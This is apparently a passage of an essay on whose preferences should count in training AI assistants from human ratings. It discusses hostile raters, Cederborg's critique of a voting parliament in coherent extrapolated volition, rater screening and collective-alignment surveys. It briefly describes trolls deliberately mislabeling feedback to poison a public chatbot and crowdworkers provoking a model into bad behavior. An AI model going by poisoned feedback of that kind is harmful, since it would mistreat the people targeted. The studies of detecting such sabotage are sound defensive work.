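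Mishra's recommendation to publish voting rules makes sense whatever one thinks of the theorem. Building models for particular groups is a weaker answer to Sen, because his paradox can arise with only two people, and any group has at least two. It also does little for W if she is not in the group.

### A few fanatics in a parliament

Bargaining looks more dangerous when the stakes are higher. In Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a powerful AI acts on what humanity would want after ideal reflection. The proposal needs a way to handle people who would still disagree. A version described in 2016 on the website Arbital gives every person a delegate in an imaginary parliament, and the delegates negotiate and vote on what the AI will do. They must negotiate as if a lottery weighted by votes would settle the outcome, although it won't. Without this rule, any majority that voted together,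 however narrow, could do whatever it liked to everyone else.

In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg (2023) imagines a tiny number of fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics who deserve to suffer as much as possible. The fanatics sincerely believe that an AI that let heretics go unpunished would be unethical, and they aren't bluffing to gain an advantage. Their delegates can vote for the maximum punishment the AI can devise, and everyone must act as if those votes might win.

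Suppose the fanatics hold 1 percent of the votes. An ordinary person counts the maximum punishment as a loss of 10,000 and a lesser punishment as a loss of 50. A 1 percent chance of the maximum is an expected loss of 100, so her delegate agrees to the lesser punishment. A fanatic values the maximum punishment of heretics at 100 and the lesser one at 10. A 1 percent chance of the maximum is worth only 1 to him, so his delegate agrees too, and the parliament votes almost unanimously to punish nearly everyone. If only one person in ten thousand were a fanatic, ordinary people would still accept the lesser punishment once the maximum was worse than a loss of 500,000. Cederborg thinks a clever enough AI could always invent something far worse than the lesser punishment. In his illustration, the lesser punishment has the AI create 10^15 minds for each heretic to care about and torment them for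 10^15 subjective years.

Every delegate prefers this deal to the lottery, just as Lewd and Prude both preferred that Prude read the book. Unanimity is a weak safeguard here, since the delegates agree only because some people want others to suffer. The fanatics also gain power by wanting something so extreme. Someone who only wanted heretics to pay slightly higher taxes could threaten them with far less.

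Cederborg traces the problem to the AI adopting preferences about a person, called Steve, who has practically no say in which ones it adopts because billions of other people outweigh him. Under the proposed rule, which covers every individual, the AI takes a preference about Steve into account only if it counts as concern for his well-being or if he would approve of the AI doing so. The fanatics' wish to hurt Steve fails both tests, so their delegates can no longer threaten him with it.

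Applied to W, the rule drops the five hostile ratings and keeps the three kind ones, as Harsanyi's filter did. Its advantage over that filter is that it also covers punishment people favor on principle, without requiring anyone to decide whether the principle hides malice. But the part about well-being lets in much interference. Some raters who wanted an assistant to refuse to help two men plan their wedding believed the men would be better off unmarried, which is arguably concern for their well-being. It might be better to rely on approval alone, because W would surely approve of her well-wishers' preferences, and the couple would reject their critics'.

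One commenter objected that a sound design should let nobody gain from threatening harm, and suggested two other constraints. People could have other people's knowledge of their existence deleted, and no outcome could include anyone who did not consent to being in it. Cederborg replied that the fanatics want all heretics punished, whether or not they remember any particular one, and that neither constraint gives Steve influence over the preferences that refer to him. This answers the first suggestion well but is weaker against the second, since minds created to be tormented would not consent either.

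A later reviewer praised the post for isolating a specific flaw but wanted a smaller example, and proposed one with five people, some cake, some spanking and one sadist. The reviewer also doubted that a real superintelligence's final values would be nearly as tidy as those of the imagined parliament. That doubt limits what the thought experiment can show about any system people are likely to build. Cederborg goes further and argues that nearly everyone should oppose launching any AI that does what a group wants, because no individual can control which preferences about her the AI adopts. That seems too strong. Having little control over a decision is dangerous when many people wish you harm or when the rules let a few of them make threats, but much less so otherwise. Raters in ordinary RLHF cannot threaten anyone, because they don't negotiate. The lesson applies mainly to designs that add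 negotiation, and those designs should settle what nobody may do to Steve before the bargaining starts.

### Choosing the jury openly

A developer can't ask everyone an assistant might mention, but it can give people like them more of a say. In 2022, Mitchell Gordon and colleagues proposed a way to do this called jury learning. It addresses tasks such as deciding whether an online comment is toxic, where groups disagree and the usual practice of following the majority of annotators overrides the minority. The developer states openly which groups should decide, and in what proportions. For online harassment, a developer might give many of the jury's seats to women and Black people, who are often targeted.

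The method trains a model to predict how each annotator would label a given comment. The developer specifies the make-up of the jury, the system draws annotators to fill the seats, and their predicted labels determine the classification. Because the jurors are simulated, a developer can change the jury for each topic and see whose votes changed the result. Gordon and colleagues asked practitioners to design juries, and those juries changed 14 percent of the classifications.

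Suppose W is not a rater, and the eight raters with a preference reflect the public, so that three in eight people favor the respectful reply. On a jury of 12 drawn from the public, that reply would get 4.5 votes on average and would usually lose. Now suppose the developer reserves six seats for people who have been targets of this sort of abuse, 90 percent of whom favor the respectful reply. The reply would then average 5.4 votes from them and 2.25 from the other six jurors, or 7.65 in all. With only three reserved seats, it would average about 6.1 votes, barely more than half.

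Nobody has to judge the hostile raters' motives under this method, and those raters can still sit on the jury. That is fairer to them than exclusion, but the protection then depends on how many seats they hold. The jurors in reserved seats may also be harsher toward W than she would be, or more tolerant of an insult that she would find unbearable, and the model may predict their views badly if few people like them supplied labels.

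The method that Wojtowicz and colleagues published in August 2026 uses weights instead of seats, so a developer can openly give some raters more influence than others. But a rater's weight applies to every request. A woman who deserves extra influence over replies about harassment would also get it over replies about tax policy. A jury suits this view better because its members can be different for each subject.

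### Being affected and being entitled to decide

The people who should decide are easy to identify when a reply has one obvious target. But if a user asks whether a city should cap rents, the answer may affect tenants, landlords, builders and people who have not yet moved there, and their interests conflict. None of these groups can have the final say over an answer meant for the general public. A developer could give each group influence in proportion to its stake, but it would then be adding up their personal preferences, much as Dworkin's corrected utilitarianism would, rather than letting the people affected decide.

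Sometimes the claims conflict directly. In the case of the failed project, W wanted the assistant to blame V, and V presumably wanted it to blame W. Dietrich and List show that a rule can respect everyone's rights only if no way of exercising them leads to a contradiction. Giving each woman a right to decide where the blame falls would fail that test. Giving each a veto would avoid the contradiction, but the assistant would then have to stay silent, which would benefit whichever woman was at fault. Evidence about who did what should settle the question, and the women's preferences don't provide any.

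People who cannot be consulted raise a different problem. Cederborg's rule depends on what Steve would approve of, so it can cover an absent person if someone predicts her answer. This is easy for W, since very few people want strangers to demean them. It is much harder if a daughter asks an assistant what to say to her mother, who has dementia and keeps asking when her dead husband will be home. The mother was always strict about honesty, but she now grieves again each time she hears the truth. Her earlier and present selves might approve of different replies, and surveying other people with dementia would not settle which self should decide. If a representative speaks for small children or animals, the view gives authority to someone other than those affected.

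Wrongdoers are the hardest case for this view. The man who wants an assistant to find his former girlfriend's new address is affected by a refusal, perhaps more than by almost any other reply. An accountant who committed tax fraud has a large stake in whether an assistant mentions it. His wish to keep it out of the answer need not be hostile to anyone, and he has more to lose from the answer than any single reader. Cederborg's rule would even help him, because other people's wish to have his fraud described accurately is partly a preference about him. It isn't concern for his well-being, and he would not approve of it.

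Sen's account of rights does better here because it gives people the final say only between options that differ solely in something private to them. Where a woman lives is not private to the man looking for her, and a fraud against the public is not private to the accountant. The choice between the two replies about W is much closer to a protected one, since they differ only in whether they demean her. The accountant has the same claim to a reply that describes his fraud without gratuitous insults, but not to one that omits the fraud.

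## Whether a rating is a vote, and how developers already filter raters

All four views treat ratings as preferences. Dworkin and Harsanyi were writing about people's wants, but a contractor who marks one reply as more helpful may not want anything from either reply. She might be guessing what the company would choose, reporting what she noticed about the replies, or taking part in a decision about how the assistant should behave. Whether a developer wrongs a hostile rater by removing him depends on which of these he was asked to do.

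### Three roles for a rater

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls these jobs extension, evidence and authority, and argues that developers rarely make clear which one they have in mind.

A rater whose job is extension applies the designers' judgment to cases they have no time to decide themselves. She should answer as they would, and they have no reason to defer to her if they think she got a comparison wrong. Unless the designers share his hostility, a hostile rater is bad at this job, and they can remove him as a matter of quality control without deciding whether his preference is legitimate. But they could remove a rater for being too kind to W on the same grounds.

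A rater who provides evidence knows or notices something the designers don't, so it would be irrational for them to ignore her. Her evidence may be about a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is correct. Suppose the failed project from earlier was V's fault, and eleven raters read the records, each with an independent 70 percent chance of blaming the right person. The majority is then right about 92 percent of the time. (Coyne mentions Condorcet's jury theorem, the general result that a majority of independent judges becomes more reliable as their number grows, if each is right more often than not.) Now suppose four of the eleven dislike W and blame her whatever the records show. The majority is then right only 33 percent of the time. If the developer removes those four, a majority of the other seven is right 87 percent of the time. When raters provide evidence, removing hostile ones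 therefore corrects a bias. Four devoted friends of W would do just as much damage if she were at fault, so the developer would have the same reason to remove them.

Ratings can also be evidence of what a community believes. If a developer wants to know how the public would react to the demeaning reply, and five people in eight would approve of it, removing the hostile raters would bias the result. Keeping them doesn't commit the developer to demeaning W, because the poll only measures what people think. The developer could also ask raters whether most people would find the reply insulting, which someone who dislikes W can answer as accurately as anyone else.

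When raters have authority, their answer gives the designers a reason to act because of who gave it, whether or not it is correct. Coyne compares a group of such raters to a small legislature. A lone contractor doesn't have this authority. A group has it only if it is a random or representative sample of the public and the developer accepts, at least implicitly, that its decisions are binding. Removing a hostile rater from such a group takes away his vote and some of the influence of the people he represents. Dworkin conceded to Hart that someone whose only vote is thrown out has a real complaint, and that concession applies here.

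Coyne says, however, that raters with a right to decide what counts as harmful must offer a reasonable view of *harmfulness*. Someone who marks the respectful reply as harmful because he wants W humiliated hasn't offered one. Coyne also cites the philosopher David Estlund, who compares political representatives to jurors, whose verdicts people have reason to accept partly because juries tend to find the truth and partly because jurors are chosen at random. Courts excuse a juror who has a grudge against the defendant, but he can still serve in other trials. A developer could similarly excuse a rater who has a grudge against W from comparisons about W and keep his other ratings.

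Coyne recommends different roles for different questions. Designers can settle matters of style themselves, while a representative group should decide how an assistant handles political controversies. For offensiveness, Coyne recommends gathering evidence about community standards and recording the share of raters who object, not only the majority's verdict. That would help W a little. If she is not a rater, the majority favors the demeaning reply by 5 to 3, but a developer who sees that three in eight raters object might well decide against it.

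### Judging replies by a standard

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that the ratings used in RLHF are mostly judgments of how good something is of its kind, such as how well a reply follows instructions. A person can recognize a good bread knife without wanting one. Likewise, a rater can judge that one reply is less harmful than another without a stake in either. Her answer depends on a standard of harmlessness, and a machine can learn roughly what that standard requires from many such answers.

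They illustrate the difference with copyright. Suppose a developer asks users whether they would enjoy an assistant that can write copyrighted short stories, and most say yes. This is good evidence of what users would enjoy, but it doesn't show that the assistant ought to write the stories. A developer who cares about whether it ought to might give copyright holders a veto. Similarly, five people's enjoyment of an insult to W is poor evidence that the insult is harmless. If the developer asked about harmlessness, their ratings are mistaken answers, and the developer can correct them without a theory of which preferences deserve to count.

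An early Anthropic project shows how much the question raters are asked matters. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, asked crowdworkers to provoke a model into bad behavior and then choose the *more* harmful of two responses. Training treated the chosen response as the worse one. If the two replies about W appeared in that task, the five hostile raters might gladly pick the demeaning one, and their choices would teach the assistant to avoid it. To hurt her, they would have to claim that the respectful reply was more harmful, knowing that this was false.

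But a standard constrains raters only if they know what it is. Bai and colleagues mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. Coyne points out that a rater given so little instruction may not know whether to apply company policy, her own view or the community's, so the dataset can mix all three. A hostile rater may also sincerely believe that contempt for W does no harm because W deserves it. And some developers do ask people what they want, for example with a thumbs-up button. The argument therefore applies to many paid ratings but not to every rating.

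### Choosing contractors in 2022

OpenAI used an input filter when it trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company hired about 40 contractors after a screening test. Candidates flagged text that might provoke strong negative feelings, including toxic, sexual, violent and political material, and ranked several outputs by quality. Researchers checked how often the candidates agreed with them on both tasks. They also scored the candidates' own replies to delicate prompts, and asked for which topics or cultural groups the candidates felt able to identify sensitive speech. The researchers asked this because they wanted a team that could recognize offense to many groups but could not legally hire by demographic criteria. They aimed for 75 percent agreement and a score of 6 out of 7 on the written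 replies, but made the final choice subjectively.

This test probably kept out some hostile people, but it didn't examine motives, and someone hostile toward a single group could easily pass. If a tenth of the items concerned a group that a candidate despised, he could get all of those wrong, agree with the researchers on 90 percent of the rest, and still score 81 percent. A candidate with no ill will could fail because she had a different idea of what is offensive. The test also didn't produce a uniform team. The screened contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time, compared with about 77 percent for a separate group that OpenAI hired without screening.

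OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they were aligning the model partly to their own preferences, since they wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases. Coyne therefore classes the project as extension, and finds it slightly inconsistent that OpenAI asked candidate raters which groups they understood. That criticism seems too harsh, because Coyne allows that designers may want raters to track an outside standard, and OpenAI's researchers apparently wanted raters who could notice offense the researchers would miss.

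The instructions could matter more than the screening. For the final evaluations, OpenAI told raters that harmless outputs treat people with kindness and respect and don't denigrate members of certain groups. If two outputs were similarly helpful but harmful in different ways, it told raters to give the lower rank to the one more likely to hurt the people most affected. For borderline cases, it told them to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from an assistant helping them with the task. This comes close to asking for a personal preference in Dworkin's sense.

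When raters produced the training data, however, OpenAI told them to put helpfulness to the user ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness. If the landlord had asked for a harsh letter, a rater who sympathized with the tenant might still have had to choose the harsh one. Removing hostile raters would not have helped the tenant, because OpenAI had told the kind raters to put the landlord first too. Most comparisons also had only one rater, so nobody could outvote a hostile one. OpenAI's researchers suggested that for text affecting a minority group, developers might want to give more weight to raters from that group.

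Anthropic chose its crowdworkers differently that year. Bai and colleagues invited highly qualified US-based workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, and looked closely at the roughly 20 people who had produced about 80 percent of the data. They kept those whose conversations with the model were sophisticated and varied, expecting that people who wrote well would also judge well. They chose not to filter workers by agreement, though they banned a small number for "very low-quality data". They later found that Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed only about 63 percent of the time.

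Coyne classes this project as evidence, because Anthropic hoped that a varied crowd would know things its researchers didn't. The policy protected raters with unusual opinions from exclusion, but it did little to keep out contempt, since someone can write well and still despise W. It also gave a few raters much of the influence, because those 20 prolific workers each supplied about 4 percent of the data on average.

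Another choice in the same project would have affected W more. Anthropic dropped every comparison in which the rater expressed only the weakest available preference. Of the ten raters, only W would remain, because eight of the others have only a slight preference and one has none. The respectful reply would then win 1 to 0, or if W is not a rater, no comparison would be left. The rule helps W here only because her enemies' preferences are weak. If they hated her intensely, it would keep their ratings and still drop those of her mild well-wishers.

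### Asking the public

A representative group has a better claim to authority than a few dozen contractors. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers at Anthropic and their partners collected principles from the public through Polis, an online platform where people write short statements and vote on each other's. They turned the results into a constitution and trained a model to follow it. Coyne thinks this method probably mixes authority and evidence, because a representative body chooses the principles and a model then interprets them.

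Polis lets organizers reject a statement before other participants vote on it. This is milder than removing a rater, since whoever wrote a rejected statement can still vote on all the others. It resembles Harsanyi's idea of excluding only the hostile part of a person. But in a group that is meant to act as a legislature, it also keeps a motion off the agenda, so the other members can't vote it down. Rejecting statements protects W only partly, because participants who dislike her can still vote down a statement that assistants should treat everyone with respect.

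For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI instead asked roughly 1,000 members of the public in 19 countries to rank particular replies. Each person saw 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four replies to each by their own preference, and explained their choices. OpenAI also had a model rank the same replies according to the Model Spec, its written description of how its models should behave. People agreed with that model about 80 percent of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

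OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes to the Model Spec and reviewed them internally. It adopted some, but not two that participants favored. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025) identifies these as political content tailored to particular audiences and erotica for adults. OpenAI was worried that the tailored content could be used for large-scale political manipulation. According to LLMBase, an AI news site, OpenAI deferred the erotica proposal because it needed more research and product work. OpenAI also noted that participants had judged replies in isolation, without weighing effects such as children's safety or emotional reliance on a chatbot.

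A person can want an assistant to write erotica or a campaign message for young farmers without wishing anybody harm. OpenAI declined to act on some survey results because of what might happen if millions of people used the model that way. It didn't question participants' motives or remove anyone from the survey, so its review worked as an output limit.

The participants were therefore advising OpenAI. In Coyne's terms, they supplied evidence about what the public wants, and the company kept the authority. That arrangement is defensible, but OpenAI also said that a key goal was to make its decisions more legitimate, and advice does much less for legitimacy than a binding vote. Coyne warns that a developer can seem to share responsibility with raters while keeping control of the result. This warning applies less to OpenAI because it was open about its internal review, though it didn't check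 the final proposals with the participants.

Ratings from a larger and more representative sample would still be advice rather than a vote. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) studied 15,000 people in representative samples from five countries and released the Community Alignment dataset, which it reports contains 233,319 comparisons. Samples like these meet Coyne's requirement that raters represent the public, but their ratings bind a developer only if the developer agrees to be bound.

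### Criteria written by the crowd

In January 2026, OpenAI published *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), which describes a method for recording some of the reasons behind people's choices. It used the same pool of about 1,000 participants. After ranking the replies to a prompt, each participant saw six criteria for a good reply and rated them from −10 (avoid this) to +10 (do this). Participants could also write and rate criteria of their own.

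The researchers then used language models to remove criteria that ignored the instructions, contradicted themselves, were unclear or too subjective, or had little to do with the prompt. About 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts remained. They did not remove criteria for being hostile, so a clear, relevant criterion that insulted some group could stay in the full dataset.

The participants themselves rejected much of the hostility. One prompt came from a manager who thinks women are too emotional for leadership and wants to avoid hiring them without getting sued. On average, participants rated helping him negatively, even within the law. For each prompt, the researchers also made a shorter list of up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict. Under the list for the manager's prompt, the assistant should challenge the stereotype and warn him about the legal risks.

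This safeguard depends on who takes part. Suppose the ten raters judge the criterion "speak of W respectfully", and give two points for each unit of strength. W rates it +8, her three well-wishers +2 each, the five hostile raters −2 each and the indifferent rater 0, for an average of +0.4. Without W, the average is about −0.44. In the full version of the method, a reply that meets a criterion gets

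average rating × (number of people who rated it)^(1/4)

before the researchers rescale the total. Respect for W is therefore worth about +0.71 if she takes part and −0.77 if she doesn't. For the short list, the researchers first reword negative criteria as positive instructions, so this one would become an instruction not to speak of her respectfully. It would probably not make the list, because its average is so close to zero, but a more strongly hostile crowd could get it there.

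Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge this danger. They say the short list often reflects the biases of participants' dominant views, and warn that training a model to maximize these scores without safeguards could amplify harmful criteria. They regard the scores mainly as a research tool for seeing where a model and a crowd disagree. This limit is sensible because the method reveals hostile criteria but does not by itself exclude them.

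### Written principles instead of raters' views

OpenAI now decides in writing how its models should handle the most contested questions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes the Model Spec as a shared framework for training and evaluating models. Anyone at the company can propose changes, and a broad group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Public feedback has led to many changes, but the public has no vote. OpenAI also publishes test scenarios that cover as much of the document as possible, so it can check a model against written rules without asking raters which behavior they prefer.

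This brings the process back to what Coyne calls extension, except that models do much of the extending. A written rule that assistants shouldn't abuse people already settles what counts as a good reply, so a rater's dislike of W can't override it. As with Constitutional AI, someone, or some model, still has to interpret words such as "abuse". Coyne notes that a model doing this draws on the text from its original training, which may reflect careful moral thought or merely common attitudes.

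Raters' judgments can also influence how a model applies the rules. In the 2025 survey, OpenAI told its ranking model simply to apply the Model Spec, but acknowledged that earlier training on human preference data had probably affected how the model interpreted it. Other ratings may still shape models' behavior directly, since OpenAI says the Model Spec isn't a full account of how it trains its models, and Anthropic still employs crowdworkers to choose between replies.

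The rules can leave gaps. Some of OpenAI's are hard limits that no user can override, while others are defaults that a user can change. The policy against abuse is a default, so the assistant should generally roast a user who asks it to. That seems right, because the user is the target of the insults. But W hasn't asked to be insulted, and the default should not let a user consent on her behalf.

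## How often raters are hostile to others, and what it does to labels and models

In the ten-rater example, half the raters dislike W. If only one rater in fifty did in a real pool, the others would nearly always outvote that person, and a filter's mistakes might outweigh its benefits. If half of a pool despises some group, counting votes won't protect that group's members. Few studies directly measure ill will among people who rate chatbot replies, but economists have measured how often people hurt strangers for no gain, and computer scientists have measured how raters' attitudes relate to their labels.

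### Punishing people who cooperate

Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran the same game in 16 cities with 1,120 undergraduates. Players in groups of four each received 20 tokens and decided how many to put into a common project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member, so the group received 1.6 tokens in total, but the contributor ended up 0.6 tokens worse off. Each group played ten rounds without punishment and ten in which members could punish one another after seeing what each had contributed. Each token a player spent on punishment took three from the person punished.

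Punishing a free rider can express a sense of fairness, but many students also punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had. This antisocial punishment was rarest in Boston, Melbourne and Nottingham and heaviest in Muscat, Athens and Riyadh. In some cities, students punished generous members as harshly as free riders. Antisocial punishment was more common in countries with a weak rule of law and weak norms of civic cooperation, and groups cooperated less where it was common. Average contributions ranged from 90 percent of the tokens in the most cooperative city to 29 percent in the least.

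One likely motive is revenge. Across the 16 cities, students were more likely to punish generous members if someone had punished them in the previous round. They didn't know who had done it, but they had reason to suspect the high contributors. The person in a prompt has usually done nothing to the rater, so these results are weak evidence of how many raters would want to hurt W. They do show that the number could vary a lot from place to place. Most earlier research on punishment came from the kinds of places where antisocial punishment is rare, and a developer who checked for hostility only among raters in Boston could badly misjudge raters elsewhere.

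### Paying to destroy a stranger's money

Other experiments leave out the common project and let people destroy each other's money. Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others' Incomes?*, found that most of their 116 participants gave up some of their own cash to do so. Celse (2021), in *Disadvantageous inequalities, effort and money burning*, puts the share at two-thirds. Inequality could explain some of this, because people in these "money-burning" games may start with different amounts and resent those who have more. Economists therefore designed the "joy of destruction" game, in which everyone starts with the same amount.

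*Experimental insights on antisocial behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2025) combined 95 studies of several such games, with 24,086 participants in 38 countries. People destroyed someone else's income about 30 percent of the time when they had the chance, although they gained no money by it. Inequality can't fully explain this. The paper's supplement, *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior*, reports that people destroyed on average 29 percent of what they could in joy of destruction games, compared with 15 percent in money-burning games. Karakostas and colleagues also found no sign that journals had inflated the rates by favoring striking results.

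The 30 percent average mostly reflects which games researchers chose to run, so it doesn't mean that 30 percent of people are malicious. The rate was 14 percent in games about cooperation and 60 percent in "vendetta" games, where players take turns stealing from each other.

The best evidence on ordinary adults comes from Slovakia. In *Nastiness in Groups*, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues (2024) gave 4,243 people, chosen to resemble the adult population, €2 each and let them pay 20 cents to destroy €1 of someone else's money. When people decided alone and knew that the other person had not destroyed any of their money, 13 percent destroyed some of that person's money. In another version, participants were placed in anonymous groups of three, and one randomly selected member's choice counted for the whole group without anyone learning whose choice it was. In that version, 21 percent chose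 to destroy money.

Bauer and colleagues then changed the game for a new sample of 3,349 adults. The other person now had no decision to make, so nobody could see him as an opponent, and participants could also pay 20 cents to give him an extra euro. Only 3.3 percent of those deciding alone paid to destroy his money, and 5.2 percent did so under cover of a group. The drop from the earlier game may be due more to the other person's passivity than to the option of helping him. In a smaller test with 808 people, 4 percent destroyed a passive person's money when they could only harm him, and 3.2 percent did when they could also help.

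In this later game, as in rating, the person affected is passive, a kind option is available, and the person deciding is a stranger. Raters also pay nothing extra to help or harm, and Bauer and colleagues let about half of the second sample do either for free. Among those deciding alone, 5.1 percent harmed the other person, and the reported averages imply that about 22 percent helped. Some of the 5.1 percent may not have cared either way, since doing harm was free.

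If a hundred raters felt this way about W, about 22 would pick the respectful reply out of kindness, five would pick the demeaning one, and the rest would have no preference. The respectful reply would therefore get more than four times as many votes as the demeaning one. General malice toward strangers can't explain a pool in which half the raters are hostile to W. Those raters would need a reason to dislike her in particular, such as the group she belongs to, how successful she is, or something they think she has done.

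The way developers organize rating could make hostility somewhat more common. Bauer and colleagues also tested 795 university students, 4 percent of whom destroyed a harmless partner's money when deciding alone. The share was 13 percent in groups whose members couldn't see each other's choices and 7 percent in groups whose members could. When members discussed the choice and decided jointly, only 2 percent of groups chose to destroy. Few of these groups had a majority for destruction beforehand, and in most of those the destructive members gave way. A contractor who works anonymously and never explains her choices is more like the students whose choices were hidden than those who had to persuade each other.

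### Envy toward people who are better off

Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, estimated how many people hold envious preferences, as well as how often they act on them. They had 174 Swiss university students repeatedly choose how to divide money between themselves and another person. They then sorted the students into types, using a statistical model that didn't assume in advance what the types would be.

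About 40 percent were strongly altruistic. On average, they would pay 86 cents to raise a poorer person's payoff by a dollar, and 19 cents to do the same for someone richer. Another 50 percent or so were mildly altruistic. The remaining 10 percent were "behindness averse", meaning they would pay 78 cents to take a dollar from someone richer. They were selfish toward anyone poorer, but would not pay to reduce that person's payoff.

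An envious rater is more likely to favor a reply that humiliates an executive or a famous singer than one that harms a tenant who owes two months' rent, because the tenant is probably worse off than the rater. Envy and contempt therefore put different people at risk, and raters who treat the poor kindly could still be hostile to the rich.

The ten percent figure may not hold outside a university. Bruhin and colleagues cite a study of about 3,500 people in Germany, in which roughly two-thirds disliked inequality whether they were ahead or behind. Such people may also want to take money from someone richer, but they would accept a loss to help someone poorer, which looks more like a sense of fairness than envy. Choices about people who are better off don't reveal which of the two motives is at work, as with the two Alices in Russell's model.

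Hostility toward groups is probably a bigger danger than hostility toward individuals. Macé and colleagues think that wanting to inflict large harms on outsiders is more widespread than a general wish to hurt people, and point to its role in genocides and war crimes. Experiments give this only modest support. Karakostas and colleagues found no clear tendency across all 95 studies to destroy more of an outsider's money than an insider's, although they did find one in money-burning and joy of destruction games alone. But many laboratory groups are artificial and last an hour, so they may be weak evidence about lifelong prejudices.

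### Prejudice in toxicity labels

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured raters' prejudices directly. They asked 641 US workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to rate how offensive and how racist 15 social media posts were. Five posts expressed prejudice against Black people, such as one whose writer said he preferred not to have a Black doctor. Five were harmless and written in African American English, a group of dialects common among Black Americans, and five contained swearing but no insult to any group. The workers then answered questions about their beliefs, including a standard set on racial attitudes.

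Workers who endorsed more racist beliefs rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.57, so differences in these beliefs could account for about a third of the variation in ratings. Conservative workers also gave lower ratings (a correlation of −0.44). These are strong relationships for survey research, but they don't mean that most raters approved of the posts. On average, White workers rated the posts 3.59 out of 5 for offensiveness, and Black workers rated them 3.85.

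Sap and colleagues' other study was closer to how developers collect labels. A smaller group of 173 workers rated 571 posts, with six workers rating each post. Workers with more racist beliefs again found anti-Black posts less racist and less offensive, although the relationship was weaker. Conservative workers rated posts in African American English as more racist than liberal workers did. Biased labels can therefore hurt Black people in two ways, by letting insults through and by marking ordinary speech as offensive.

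Most of these raters probably weren't hostile in Harsanyi's sense. The racism scale covers denying that racial inequality exists as well as resentment toward minorities. A person who denies the inequality may sincerely see nothing wrong with a post and wish nobody harm. Sap and colleagues also found that people who thought even hateful speech should be free from censorship rated the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a correlation of −0.47. They may have been applying a principle about speech, or they may have found the principle convenient because they already agreed with the posts. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* found a similar disagreement among 1,500 people who described in their own words how an AI should behave. Some wanted guardrails, and others rejected them, at times as censorship.

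*Hope vs. Hate* (Pofcher, Homan and colleagues, 2025) reports more open hostility. The researchers collected YouTube comments on news videos about gay, bisexual and transgender people, and had a Republican, a Democrat and an independent each label 3,750 of them as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant toward that community. The labels were strongly associated with the raters' politics. In an open feedback box at the end, many raters thanked the researchers for an interesting task, but some wrote homophobic remarks. The homophobic feedback is better evidence of ill will than any label, because someone who had only misread a YouTube comment would have no reason to write it.

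Differences between demographic groups are much weaker evidence. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (2025) collected 27,375 ratings of AI replies from 1,095 people in the United States and Germany. Men rated the replies 18 percent less toxic than women did. The gap might mean some men don't mind insults to others, but it could equally mean that women notice more toxicity or use the scale differently.

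*Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025) found no significant difference between men and women in how they labeled tweets for sexism. Ethnicity mattered far more. The odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those of a White annotator, while a Latino annotator's odds were a little under half those of a White annotator. If a White annotator had an even chance of calling a tweet sexist, a comparable Black annotator would have about an 85 percent chance and a Latino annotator about 32 percent. Few people would attribute these differences to hostility toward women among White and Latino annotators. On these figures, removing male annotators would do almost nothing to reduce sexism.

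### Deciding whom a machine should spare

People sometimes rank others' worth without wishing anyone harm. The largest collection of such judgments comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors what a driverless car should do if its brakes failed and somebody had to die. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analyzed about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. The visitors were volunteers, and many were young, educated men.

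Visitors' strongest preferences were to spare humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to spare people of higher social status, such as an executive over a homeless person, and they spared dogs more often than criminals. The preference for high status was stronger in countries with more economic inequality.

By the test for hostility, a visitor who sacrifices the homeless man isn't hostile to him, since she would presumably be delighted if the car stopped in time and nobody died. Her preference is external, because she is judging whose life matters more, so Dworkin's filter would discard it. Harsanyi's would keep it. Yet this preference could do the homeless man more damage than the malice of a few people who actively wish him ill, because it is so common. (Ethics rules for automated driving in Germany forbid choosing victims by personal characteristics,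 whatever the public prefers.)

The design may exaggerate how much people care about status. Visitors had to choose one group and couldn't ask the car to ignore status. A person who thinks the two lives count equally still has to choose, and even a faint preference for the executive could decide it. The same can happen when raters must choose between two finished replies.

### Trolls in a public chatbot

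Meta expected some users to sabotage the feedback when it released BlenderBot 3, an experimental chatbot, to the American public in August 2022. Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, studied how to learn from "helpers" while ignoring "trolls". In their test, a model learns to tell safe language from toxic language while some simulated users deliberately give it bad labels.

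Methods that look for suspicious users generally worked better than methods that look for suspicious individual labels, because trolls tend to misbehave repeatedly and honest users make only occasional mistakes. The results were similar for real conversations collected after release.

A troll's preference may be mischievous without being hostile to anyone affected. He might, for example, find it funny to make a company's chatbot swear. Sincere prejudice is also harder to catch this way, because a rater who despises one group can label everything else conscientiously and have a good overall record. A method that judges users by how well their labels fit everyone else's relies on most users being honest. In the ten-rater pool, where five people favor the demeaning reply, such a method might well classify W's three well-wishers as trolls.

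### What passes from labels into models

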